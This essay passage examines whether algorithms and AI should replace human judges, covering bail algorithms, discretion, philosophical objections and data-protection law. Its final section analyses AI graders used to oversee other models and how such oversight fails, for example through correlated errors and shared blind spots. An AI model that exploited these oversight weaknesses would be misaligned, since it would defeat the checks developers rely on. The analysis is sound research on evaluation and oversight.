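The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about the same experience, politics and release rates as the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also began to jail more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

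So discretion was useful here, but mostly when exercised by one judge in ten. A court could let judges override the algorithm only if their record showed that they did it well, or it could record the useful facts and add them to the algorithm. Both options require a way to measure success. The law in this city required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so releasing a risky defendant out of pity was a legal error. A sentencing judge who shows pity may be doing the job properly, and no later event will show whether the decision was right.

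Algorithmic recommendations also change how judges use their discretion, even when the judges make the final decision. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision, since a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if it goes wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges differed in how far they followed the advice.

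### Mercy, bias and bad laws

The strongest argument for discretion is that nobody can write a rule that covers every situation. Speed limits don't account for the driver on the way to hospital, and any list of exceptions will be incomplete. Shay and colleagues argued that the law relies on people to notice circumstances that call for a lighter or heavier response, and that machines would reduce justice to "compassionless indifference". An official who may bend the rule can be the only protection for someone in an unforeseen situation.

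The discretion that lets judges notice relevant details also lets irrelevant ones influence them. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the 2018 bail study, writes that different judges treat the same kind of defendant very differently, and that a single judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, report that Black defendants in their data were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to have to put up money for their release.

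A judge's sympathy for one person isn't always mercy, because it can also change other people's rights. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy describes experiments in which judges considered whether a jail could strip-search every new inmate. They were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the challenger was a female student arrested at a protest than when the challenger was a man arrested for a violent crime, even though they knew their ruling would cover all inmates. Pity for the student can be a good reason to go easy on her, but it doesn't justify giving everyone a different constitutional right from the one they would have had if the man had sued first.

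These examples suggest separating decisions about what a rule means for everybody from decisions about what should happen to one person. When judges decide what a rule means, people mostly want consistency, so the indifference to sympathy that GPT-4o and GPT-5 showed is an advantage. When the decision is about one person, a judge who can't be moved at all is missing something, although the evidence from Florida and from bail courts gives little reason to trust that an average official will be moved by the right things.

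Discretion also affects how laws change. In a column written with Rapoport, the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says that when the law compels a result she dislikes, she will "hold my nose and do it". Her verdict is then the same as a formalist machine's, but comparing verdicts would miss what else she does. She may add a footnote explaining that a higher court's ruling on student loans left her no choice, and urging that court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers when they are heading for a result they will regret, and suggests that they settle.

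According to Robohub's account of the discussion, Hartzog called perfect prevention even more problematic than perfect enforcement. One drawback is that the law has less chance to change, because new exceptions often begin with someone who broke a rule for a good reason. A driver who is automatically fined for speeding on the way to hospital can contest the fine, and a court may create an exception. If the car cannot exceed the limit, there is no fine to contest and so no case in which a court could create that exception.

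Discretion can also keep a bad law from being repealed, a point its defenders tend to neglect. If officers excuse respectable people from a harsh rule, those best placed to get it repealed never feel its effects, and the rule stays in force against everyone else. In Fresno, meters caught people whom inspectors had always missed. Full enforcement was unpleasant, but it made the city decide what watering rules it wanted, and the council rewrote them within a year.

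### Which discretion a program can have

A program can easily be given any freedom that someone can describe in advance. A town can give its camera a tolerance of 5 mph, a warning for the first offence and a lower fine for a clean record. These are now rules, not discretion in the strict sense, and people will adjust to them. If drivers learn that the camera doesn't ticket anyone going up to 5 mph over, 35 becomes the real limit on a 30 mph road. The town gains consistency and a policy it can defend in public.

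An automated traffic system can make exceptions for emergencies if it receives the relevant facts, but a camera can't detect that a passenger is in labour. A town could let drivers submit a hospital record and have a program cancel the fine. This would replace part of what a police officer did, but only after the driver had received the fine and done the paperwork.

Vague standards are harder for a machine to apply, but no longer impossible. GPT-5 applied South Dakota's "most significant relationship" test without a mistake. But replacing many judges with one model removes the variation in their answers. Where the law permits either of two outcomes, a hundred judges will produce some of each, and higher courts can see how both work out before choosing between them. One model is likely to produce the same outcome nearly every time, which in effect creates a new rule that no court or legislature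 adopted.

The models were worst at the kind of discretion needed to depart from a clear rule when following it would be unjust. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that a court could work around this by running a model twice, once with instructions to follow the law and once with instructions to do justice, and sending the case to a human judge whenever the answers differ. Someone would first have to check that the model's answers about what is just are close enough to the public's. The court would also save less money by automating, since it would have to keep enough judges for the hard cases.

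Some discretion depends on things an official sees that aren't in any file, such as the roadside behaviour that may have guided Florida's officers or the signs of mental illness that the best bail judges seem to have noticed. A program loses this information unless a person notices and records it. But the results of the other 90% of bail judges suggest that much of this discretion was useless or harmful.

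Automation also takes away the freedom to refuse. An officer who thinks a law is wicked can ignore people breaking it, and if enough officers do the same, the law goes unenforced whatever the government wants. Cameras will enforce it for as long as someone maintains them. The programmers could refuse, but there are far fewer of them, and a government needs only a handful to agree. Police have also used this freedom to ignore crimes against people they despised, and a machine that recorded every such crime would have stopped them from doing so.

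## What a judged person is owed

Some people would object to a machine judge even if a court solved every problem of scale, shared errors, memory and discretion. They reject step 3 of the mere substitution argument, the claim that who judges makes no moral difference in itself. They think a court owes the people it judges something besides correct verdicts, though they disagree about what that is.

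### Reasons or predictions

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, assumes that the machine predicts rulings perfectly. He imagines a Martian physicist who tracks every particle in the universe and can therefore predict the ink marks on tomorrow's court rulings, and a "syntax monster" that predicts the same rulings, word for word, from patterns in earlier texts. If one of them were made a judge and ruled that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, Tom might ask why. The Martian could only describe the physical causes that would have led a human judge's printer to produce this ruling, which would give Tom no reason to pay.

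The argument has three premises:

1. A judge should reach a decision on a basis that could at least count as a justification, such as a rule or a precedent.
2. An AI system reaches its decisions through statistical correlations.
3. A correlation is not the kind of thing that could justify a legal decision.
4. So an AI system can't make valid legal decisions, even if all its verdicts are correct.

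Premise 1 is about what a good legal system should demand, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that a legal system could exist without that demand. The demand is also modest, since even a judge who applies a bad rule mechanically meets it, because "there is a rule" is the right kind of answer to Tom's question. Economists don't have to meet this demand when they forecast the market, so the syntax monster could replace them without this loss.

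Volokh asks only that a machine's written reasons support its result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that a bystander could write equally good reasons for the Martian's ruling, and those reasons still wouldn't be the basis of the ruling. He adds that the law often supports more than one outcome. In those cases, whether a court's choice is right depends partly on the process behind it, which people must be able to defend in advance. This is his best point, because a persuasive opinion does little to show that a ruling is right if someone could write an equally persuasive one for the other side.

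Premise 2 is harder to accept. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that data-driven AI only predicts what people would regard as correct, and that saying it "decides" is a metaphor. No test of a machine's rulings could confirm this, since he assumes those rulings match a human's. GPT-5's correct rulings in Posner and Saran's experiment look like rule-following, but a perfect predictor would have given the same rulings.

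Someone might object that human judgment also depends on brain processes that involve no understanding of reasons. He answers that conscious human reasoning can't be reduced to the activity of neurons, but an algorithm can be reduced to what happens in its circuits. That may be true, but it is a claim about how particular systems work, and he offers little evidence for it. A model that works through a statute's conditions in writing, and rules differently when one isn't met, might be doing more than he acknowledges.

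Juries are also a problem for his argument, because they don't give reasons and each juror may have a different one. He sketches several replies but isn't sure any of them works, and says he may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury.

### A judge in the same position

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson look for an objection that better technology won't remove. They doubt that people will always catch errors that machines miss, so they rely on democratic equality instead:

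1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
2. A machine can't stand trial or suffer punishment.
3. So a machine should not judge people, however good its verdicts are.

Their main example is the criminal jury, where jurors can look at the defendant and think, "That could have been me." Their argument would allow robot judges once there are also robot defendants.

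It is unclear how real the possibility of changing places has to be. A wealthy judge is very unlikely ever to be charged with stealing food. If a possibility in principle is enough, the defendant gains little from it, and if the risk has to be substantial, many human judges fail the test too. Automation might preserve some of what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value if a system's designers have to live under it. That prospect put off the West Point students who wrote the speeding programs, so it might make designers more careful, although a programmer never has to face the driver.

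Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, is more concerned with what happens between the judge and the person in front of her. She uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term "recognition respect", meaning the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. Judges and doctors have duties to particular people because of their roles.
2. When they make a decision that will change someone's life, those duties include seeing that person as a moral equal and taking responsibility for the decision.
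3. Only a moral agent can do this, and an AI system isn't one.
4. So a judge who hands such a decision to an AI system fails the person, even if the decision is right.

Susienka adds that judges harm themselves and their society by handing over these decisions. Someone who has to pronounce a harsh sentence may start to ask whether the law is too harsh, and fewer people will ask that question in a society that automates its sentences.

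Human judges don't always give defendants this recognition either. In a busy court, a bail hearing may last a few minutes, and the judge may barely look up. Susienka can fairly answer that a duty still exists when people neglect it, and that we can blame a judge who does. It is harder to say how much recognition is worth. Suppose human judges wrongly convict 10 out of every 100 innocent defendants, and a program wrongly convicts 5. Keeping the human judges might give all 100 the recognition they deserve, but it would also convict five more of them, and most of us would rather be acquitted by a machine than wrongly convicted by a person.

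Susienka accepts that automation may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone from a group that courts have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge. She wants the public to debate when a person should have a right to a human decision. Her argument identifies the loss of recognition as a real loss that a government should count, but it doesn't show that this loss outweighs every gain.

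### Answering for a ruling

Plato's *Laws* describes two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves, prescribes without explanation and hurries off to the next patient. The other treats free citizens, listens to them and prescribes nothing until they consent. Tasioulas quotes the passage in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* before arguing against Volokh's view that only results matter.

He uses a narrow idea of the rule of law, which leaves out democracy and human rights and should therefore be the easiest for a machine to satisfy. It requires laws to be clear, public and stable, and officials to act in line with them. Tasioulas thinks these requirements matter mainly because they respect people's ability to weigh reasons and decide for themselves. One form that respect can take is answerability, which means that whoever applied the law to you can explain and defend what they did. This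 gives the following argument:

1. The rule of law exists mainly to respect people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them.
2. To respect that ability fully, a judge must take the law as a reason for the decision and be able to answer for it.
3. An AI system that can't weigh reasons for itself can't do either.
4. So something of the rule of law is missing from its rulings, even if they always match the law.

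Tasioulas compares this to choosing a life partner. We want to choose well, but we also want to make the choice ourselves, even if a parent or a government analyst would choose better. He thinks such concerns should be weighed against the benefits of automating a given kind of decision, but don't settle whether to automate it.

An institution can keep its software and still provide some answerability by naming an official who must explain and defend each decision. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, similarly demands that a responsible person express the law's reasons in language. He points out that automation moves human responsibility to the people who write the code rather than abolishing it. He accepts a chatbot issuing fishing licences. Serious decisions are harder, because an official who doesn't know why the program ruled as it did can defend the choice of program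 but not the ruling.

### Do human judges explain themselves?

Volokh doubts that human judges can always explain their decisions. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox 2026) makes a stronger claim: even a conscientious judge who knows her own reasons will often not give them. People who object to opaque machines usually want an explanation that matches how the judge actually decided, not just a plausible justification. Cox argues that human judges who are unsure what they ought to do, and who respond rationally to that uncertainty, don't generally give such an explanation.

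Suppose a judge has to decide whether to evict a tenant. The literal wording of the statute favours the landlord, and its purpose favours the tenant. The judge is 60% confident that she ought to follow the wording. A wrongful refusal would cost the landlord some rent, and a wrongful eviction would cost the tenant her home, which the judge considers five times as bad. If a wrongful refusal counts as 1:

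expected harm of refusing = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

expected harm of evicting = 0.4 × 5 = 2

The judge refuses to evict the tenant, even though she thinks the landlord is probably right. In her written opinion, she will probably defend the statute's purpose and leave out this calculation. The tenant gets a good justification, but not the explanation that critics demand of a machine.

If Cox is right, a demand for matching explanations is no reason to prefer human judges. But her point doesn't refute Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who asks for much less. The judge weighed a statute's wording, its purpose and the harm to two people, all of which could help justify a decision. Cox's point is also compatible with answerability, because the landlord could in principle ask the judge how she decided, and she could tell him.

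Cox doesn't conclude that machines should take over. Defenders of machine judges often reply to every objection that people are entitled only to a better decision, whoever makes it, and she answers that this assumes somebody knows what "better" means. If programmers tell the machine only to follow whichever view of the law is more likely to be right, it will evict the tenant. They could tell it to consider the stakes as well, but then they would have to decide how much worse it is to lose a home than to lose some rent, and they might be unsure of that too.

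### How fair people find a machine judge

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested what ordinary Americans think by having them read about a man, John Smith, who lost his case before either a human or an algorithm. In the first study, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The second study used only the bail case.

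Some participants read that John had a hearing. When the judge was an algorithm, this meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. Some also read that the decision was "interpretable", meaning anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. Everyone then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows the average effect of each change.

| Change | First study (1,710 people) | Second study (5,086 people) |
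|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Interpretable instead of not | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second study, an algorithm that offered both a hearing and an interpretable decision was rated about the same as a human judge who offered neither. But offering both raised the ratings of human judges by about as much as those of algorithms, so a government that replaces a judge who already holds hearings and explains her decisions can't expect to close the gap this way.

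The type of case affected ratings more than whether the judge was human. The results of the first study imply an average rating of about 4.4 for an algorithm that sentenced John to prison, and 3.6 for a human arbitrator who refused him a refund. The gap between ratings of humans and machines also didn't clearly grow when the stakes were higher, which is surprising if people share Susienka's concern about life-changing decisions.

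Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred human judges. Beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the preference, and beliefs about thoroughness explained 27%. Whether the judge understood John's perspective explained 12%, and whether John had a chance to voice his arguments explained only 2%. These estimates depend on assumptions the researchers couldn't test. If the estimates are roughly right, many people would accept a machine judge once they believed it was accurate. Every participant in the bail study had read that the judge or algorithm was very accurate, but they didn't simply take this on trust.

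None of this shows whether machine judges are fair. The participants read about a stranger's case and had nothing to lose, and people can be wrong about whether a process is fair. Chen and colleagues warn that a court could raise its ratings by holding long hearings that never change the result or by giving soothing but false explanations. Ebrahimi Afrouzi and Susienka could also say that their claim is about what courts owe people, which doesn't depend on how many people ask for it. The ratings still matter in practice, because people are more likely to obey a legal system they consider fair.

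### When a human signature is empty

The usual compromise, and a popular one, is to let the machine recommend and have a human make the final decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 7,651 people, in which adding a human reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The gap closed even when the reviewer did very little. This worried the researchers because a token human could make a bad algorithm look legitimate, a danger they call "human-washing".

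An official's signature on a decision may not reflect the official's own judgment. An official who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Another may lack the evidence to disagree, or may expect trouble for disagreeing. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that such people can become "moral crumple zones", whose main role is to take the blame for a system they only partly control.

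Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks the compromise fails even with a diligent reviewer. If the reviewer decides the case afresh, the machine's decision was redundant, and if she doesn't, the ruling still has no proper basis. But the machine's decision isn't necessarily redundant when the reviewer decides afresh, because a draft that finds the relevant documents and sets out each side's case can save her days of work.

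Judges don't always defer to the machine. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, reports that risk assessment tools have had little or no effect on bail and sentencing decisions. But most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An agency may therefore have to choose between reviewers who change nothing and reviewers who make decisions less accurate, unless it can find and train the few who improve them.

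An agency can at least measure whether its reviewers are paying attention by including some recommendations it knows are wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used this method with education experts, giving them student work with a deliberately inaccurate score attributed to either a person or an AI. If reviewers in a benefits office approve nearly all the planted mistakes, their review does not protect applicants from wrong decisions.

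### Legal rights to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A separate directive covers police and criminal courts.

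Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company might try to escape it by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Having a bank employee at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily exempt it from the article.

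In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. That would remove one argument against replacing human judges, which is that automation isn't "necessary" where a person could do the job. The change needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law.

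The UK has loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows organisations to make significant decisions automatically, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a token reviewer shouldn't count as human involvement.

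These laws mostly bring in a human after the machine has decided, and often only if the person asks. That may be enough for someone who wants a mistake corrected or an official to answer for it, but not for Susienka, who thinks a person should make the decision in the first place. A right to ask also helps less than it seems to if few people know about it, as Michigan found when it made people apply for expungement.

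### An arbitrator that both sides chose

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that runs private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it. The system analyses their documents and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it.

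The objections to machine judges are weakest when two companies have agreed to let a machine settle a dispute over an unpaid invoice. They could lawfully have settled it by tossing a coin, so they can hardly complain that the procedure they chose relies on correlations. Nobody is on trial for a crime, and the result is unlikely to be the worst moment of anyone's life. The companies may also care more about getting paid this month than about who reads the file.

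The signature still matters, because American courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision, even when it contains a legal mistake. If the human arbitrator reads only the draft, no one may check it against the documents. The parties could protect themselves by asking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the result.

Consent would mean much less if the same system spread to consumer disputes. The retailer's terms of purchase required John Smith to take his camera dispute to arbitration, and few customers read such terms or can negotiate them. A retailer that added an AI arbitrator to its terms could say that every customer had agreed, but most would find out only when something they bought turned out to be broken.

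## AI systems that grade other AI systems

When a machine judges machine-written text rather than a driver or a defendant, most of the objections about dignity, mercy and old records no longer apply. Nobody owes a chatbot's answer a hearing or a second chance. The mere substitution argument therefore looks safer here than anywhere else, and developers of AI systems act on it constantly. But the grades still affect people, because they influence how the next model behaves and whether a company releases it.

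### From human raters to AI graders

A language model is first trained to predict text, which doesn't necessarily make it a good assistant. In the training method that became standard around 2022, companies therefore had people choose between pairs of answers, then trained a second model to predict those choices. The second model scored huge numbers of new answers, and further training made the chatbot more likely to produce the kinds of answer that scored well. People also rated finished models so that developers could tell whether a new version was better than the old one.

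To use a model as a grader, a developer gives it a prompt containing the question, one or two answers and usually a rubric, which lists what a good answer should do. The model returns a score or a preference, often with reasons. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers use these verdicts to compare models, to supply the reward in training and to filter machine-written training data.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, explains the choice between having a grader pick the better of two answers and having it score each answer separately. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly as models are added, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring each answer separately avoids these comparisons, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores may shift when the developer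 changes the grader.

The main attraction of AI graders is cost. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports paying about $4,000 for 100,000 judgments by GPT-4, or four cents each. Graders are also fast, and Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that they avoid human problems such as fatigue and misread guidelines. Graders aren't perfectly consistent, though. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that, allowing for randomness in a grader's answers, the less likely verdict still had at least a one in five chance for 43% of pairs.

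### The same accuracy, different mistakes

*Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about meetings, uses the substitution argument. It cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other, to suggest that a model can be a reasonably reliable stand-in for people. This is the looser form of step 2, which requires only verdicts a competent person might have given.

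Suppose a developer wants to know which of a model's answers are harmful. Of 1,000 answers, 900 are ordinary and 100 are of a rare harmful kind. Human raters get 10% of each kind wrong. The AI grader gets 4% of the ordinary answers wrong and 64% of the harmful ones. Suppose also the raters and the grader make their mistakes independently of one another.

| | Human rater | AI grader |
|---|---|---|
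| Ordinary answers wrongly flagged | 90 | 36 |
| Harmful answers missed | 10 | 64 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with another human rater | 82% | 82% |

Two human raters agree on 82% of answers, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The grader also agrees with a human rater 82% of the time, but they agree on about 87% of ordinary answers and only 39% of harmful ones. Because harmful answers are just a tenth of the total, slightly better agreement on the rest offsets the low agreement on them.

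The grader raises fewer than half as many false alarms as the human rater. A developer who thinks a false alarm is as bad as a missed harmful answer has no reason to prefer either judge. If a missed harmful answer counts as ten false alarms, the human rater's mistakes add up to 190 and the grader's to 676. An agreement figure can't show which judge is better, because that depends on what the developer is trying to prevent.

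Having three judges vote on each answer widens the gap between human raters and the AI grader. Three human raters who make independent errors will miss about three of the 100 harmful answers, while three copies of the grader that always make the same errors will still miss 64.

A cheap grader can make up for some of the dangerous answers it misses by reading far more answers than people can. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 times. People who read 1,000 answers probably won't see one. A grader that reads a million will come across about 100 and, with the error rates above, flag 36 of them. It will also flag about 40,000 harmless answers, so people still have to check what it flags. But 1,000 answers drawn from the flagged ones will contain about nine times as many dangerous ones as 1,000 drawn at random from the full million. Used this way, the grader helps people choose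 what to read first but doesn't replace them.

### A test for replacing a rater

Researchers often report how closely a grader matches the majority of human raters, but there is no agreed figure at which the match is good enough. Individual raters don't always match the majority either. Calderon and colleagues therefore devised the "alternative annotator test", which asks whether a grader represents a group of raters as well as one of its own members does. It works like this:

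1. At least three people label the same sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the grader labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher checks how well that person's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the grader's label does.
3. The researcher works out how often the grader did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the grader. A tie counts for both.
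4. The researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's figure, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. If the grader's figure is still higher, by more than chance would explain, the grader beats that person.
6. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests at once. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

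If two raters call an answer harmful and a third, set aside for comparison with the grader, calls it harmless, a grader that says "harmful" does better than the third rater on that item. If the grader and all three raters agree, the grader and the third rater tie.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, the strongest of them GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten sets of human labels. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, the set of conversations Zheng and colleagues had used to promote AI graders. The experts in this sample agreed with each other only 66% of the time when they could call a tie. The test is harder to pass when people disagree, so a failure doesn't prove that a grader is worse than people.

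Results also varied within a single task. Every model that could read images of skin lesions passed on questions about colour, but the models had trouble with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A developer who pooled the questions would not have known which answers to trust.

Calderon and colleagues describe a weakness in their own test. In one set of labels, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. A grader that always gave the top score would pass, because it would tie with the experts on at least 89% of the items. Mistral 7B, one of the weaker models, passed on consistency, and it was the only model whose scores were as lopsided as the experts'.

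The grader in the harmful-answers example would also pass, provided the sample is large enough. It scores exactly the same as any one human rater, which is good enough once the researcher subtracts an allowance. Calderon and colleagues propose a correction that gives rare labels more weight. If harmful and ordinary answers counted equally, the grader would fall about 19 percentage points behind the human rater, which is more than the allowance for either trained raters or crowd workers.

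In November 2026, a team that includes Calderon published a successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues), which no longer requires the same people to label every item. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the grader's label, and checks whether the panel agrees about as well as before. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth. The measure of agreement corrects for chance, so a grader gets little credit for hardly ever flagging anything. The grader from the example would fail because it would raise disagreement on this measure from 0.61 to 0.73, about twice the permitted increase.

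Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones like GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 20 sets of labels. Only 35% of the combinations passed, or 47% when each model used its best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 sets. No model passed on the persuasiveness or loneliness sets. The team could check the test itself on one set of images with known correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as people on that set, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

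These results count against adopting AI graders as a general policy, but they also show that replacing human judges with AI is sound for some tasks. In most of the cases that passed, panel members agreed more closely when the panel included the AI grader than when it included a third person.

Even the newer test can't detect a mistake that the grader shares with the human raters. If the raters all fail to notice that a confident medical answer is wrong, the test counts the grader as correct when it misses the error too. The test can also hide differences between groups of people. Omar and colleagues tested four models on a set of labels about the safety of chatbot conversations. All four passed when compared with all the raters, but three failed when compared with Latinx raters alone.

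### How much human labelling a grader can save

A developer who distrusts a grader can still use it, usually by collecting a few expert labels to correct the pass rate it produces over a large number of answers. Suppose a grader passes 93% of 100,000 answers. Experts check 500 of them and pass 90%, while the grader passes 93% of the same 500. The developer subtracts three percentage points from the grader's overall pass rate and estimates that 90% of all the answers are good.

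*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that an AI grader can save at most half of the expert labels if it is no more accurate than the model it grades. This is a mathematical result about answers that are either right or wrong, so it doesn't go out of date as models improve.

The corrected estimate is right on average, but it is only as precise as the experts' estimate of the grader's bias. Unlimited free verdicts from the grader don't help with that. What matters is how well the grader's verdicts track the experts'. If *r* is the correlation between them:

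largest share of expert labels saved = *r*²

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better when experts label a random sample. They then show that *r*² can't exceed 0.5 when the grader is wrong at least as often as the model.

To see why, take a model that gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and a grader that is 90% accurate. The grader makes ten mistakes, as many as there are bad answers. In the best case it catches all ten bad answers, but then its ten mistakes must all be false alarms, so when it flags an answer there is only an even chance that the answer is bad. The saving depends on which mistakes the grader makes:

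| The grader's ten mistakes | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|
| Ten false alarms | 44% |
| Five false alarms and five missed bad answers | 20% |
| Ten missed bad answers | 0% |

All three graders are 90% accurate. The last one passes everything, so its verdicts contain no information about this model. The grader in the harmful-answers example would save about 14% of expert labels, while the human raters in that example, who are equally accurate, would save about 39% if they did the same job. Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit applies to crowd workers as much as to machines, so it does not in itself justify using cheap human labour.

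Without correction, a grader can rank models in the wrong order. For example, a grader might be able to answer 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 70 and 10 others right, while Model B gets the same 70 and 20 others right, so B is better by 90 to 80. But if the grader marks their answers against its own, A scores 90 and B scores 80, because the grader marks their extra correct answers wrong and the mistakes they share with it right.

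A grader that agrees with experts 90% of the time might still overrate one model by ten points and underrate another by ten. A developer who knows only the agreement rate can therefore trust the grader to rank only models more than 20 points apart. The best models usually differ by a few points at most, so Dorner and colleagues calculate that the agreement rate would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the right order on its own. The errors may be less lopsided in practice, but a high agreement rate can't show whether they are.

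Dorner and colleagues' experiments with 2024 models fit the theory. The possible saving in labels stayed below half, often far below, except when the graders were much stronger than the model they were grading. The limit also loosens when the grader makes fewer mistakes in grading than the model makes in answering. If it makes half as many, the standard correction could save up to three quarters of the labels. Graders may well have this advantage when an answer is easier to check than to produce.

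*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) addresses a narrower question: whether an update has made a model worse. If the old and new versions give the same answer to 950 of 1,000 questions, those answers can't show any difference, so experts need to consider only the other 50. A grader can pick which of the 50 look most suspicious. If it picks badly, it wastes some of the experts' time but doesn't invalidate the result. This method can reduce the experts' work by far more than half, but the developer learns only whether the new version is worse than the old one, and both could be bad.

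*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing systems either treat an AI grader's verdicts as the truth or adjust them by rules of thumb.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

Early studies found that models tend to prefer their own answers, so developers often chose a grader from another company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that graders also favour other models that resemble them, so using another company's grader is not enough to avoid bias.

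Researchers measured how similar two models were by how much their answers overlapped beyond what their accuracy would predict, counting different wrong answers as a difference. Nine AI graders without an answer key then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, judged a smaller model from its own family to be 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B, from another company, to be 67% correct. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

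Every grader gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it. The link was weaker but still present after Goel and colleagues accounted for better models deserving higher marks. They acknowledge that this is a correlation and doesn't show that similarity causes the higher marks. To show that, somebody would have to make a model less similar to the grader without making it less capable.

Language models tend to make similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came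 from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models.

A stronger grader makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain are more likely to be ones the graded model also makes. The total number of shared mistakes can therefore rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger, and a developer has to measure this for the task in question.

Kim and colleagues also used the strongest model from each company as a grader, treating its answers as the answer key. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself. As a result, models look closer in ability than they are. The distortion is worst for the newest and best models, whose abilities developers most want to measure.

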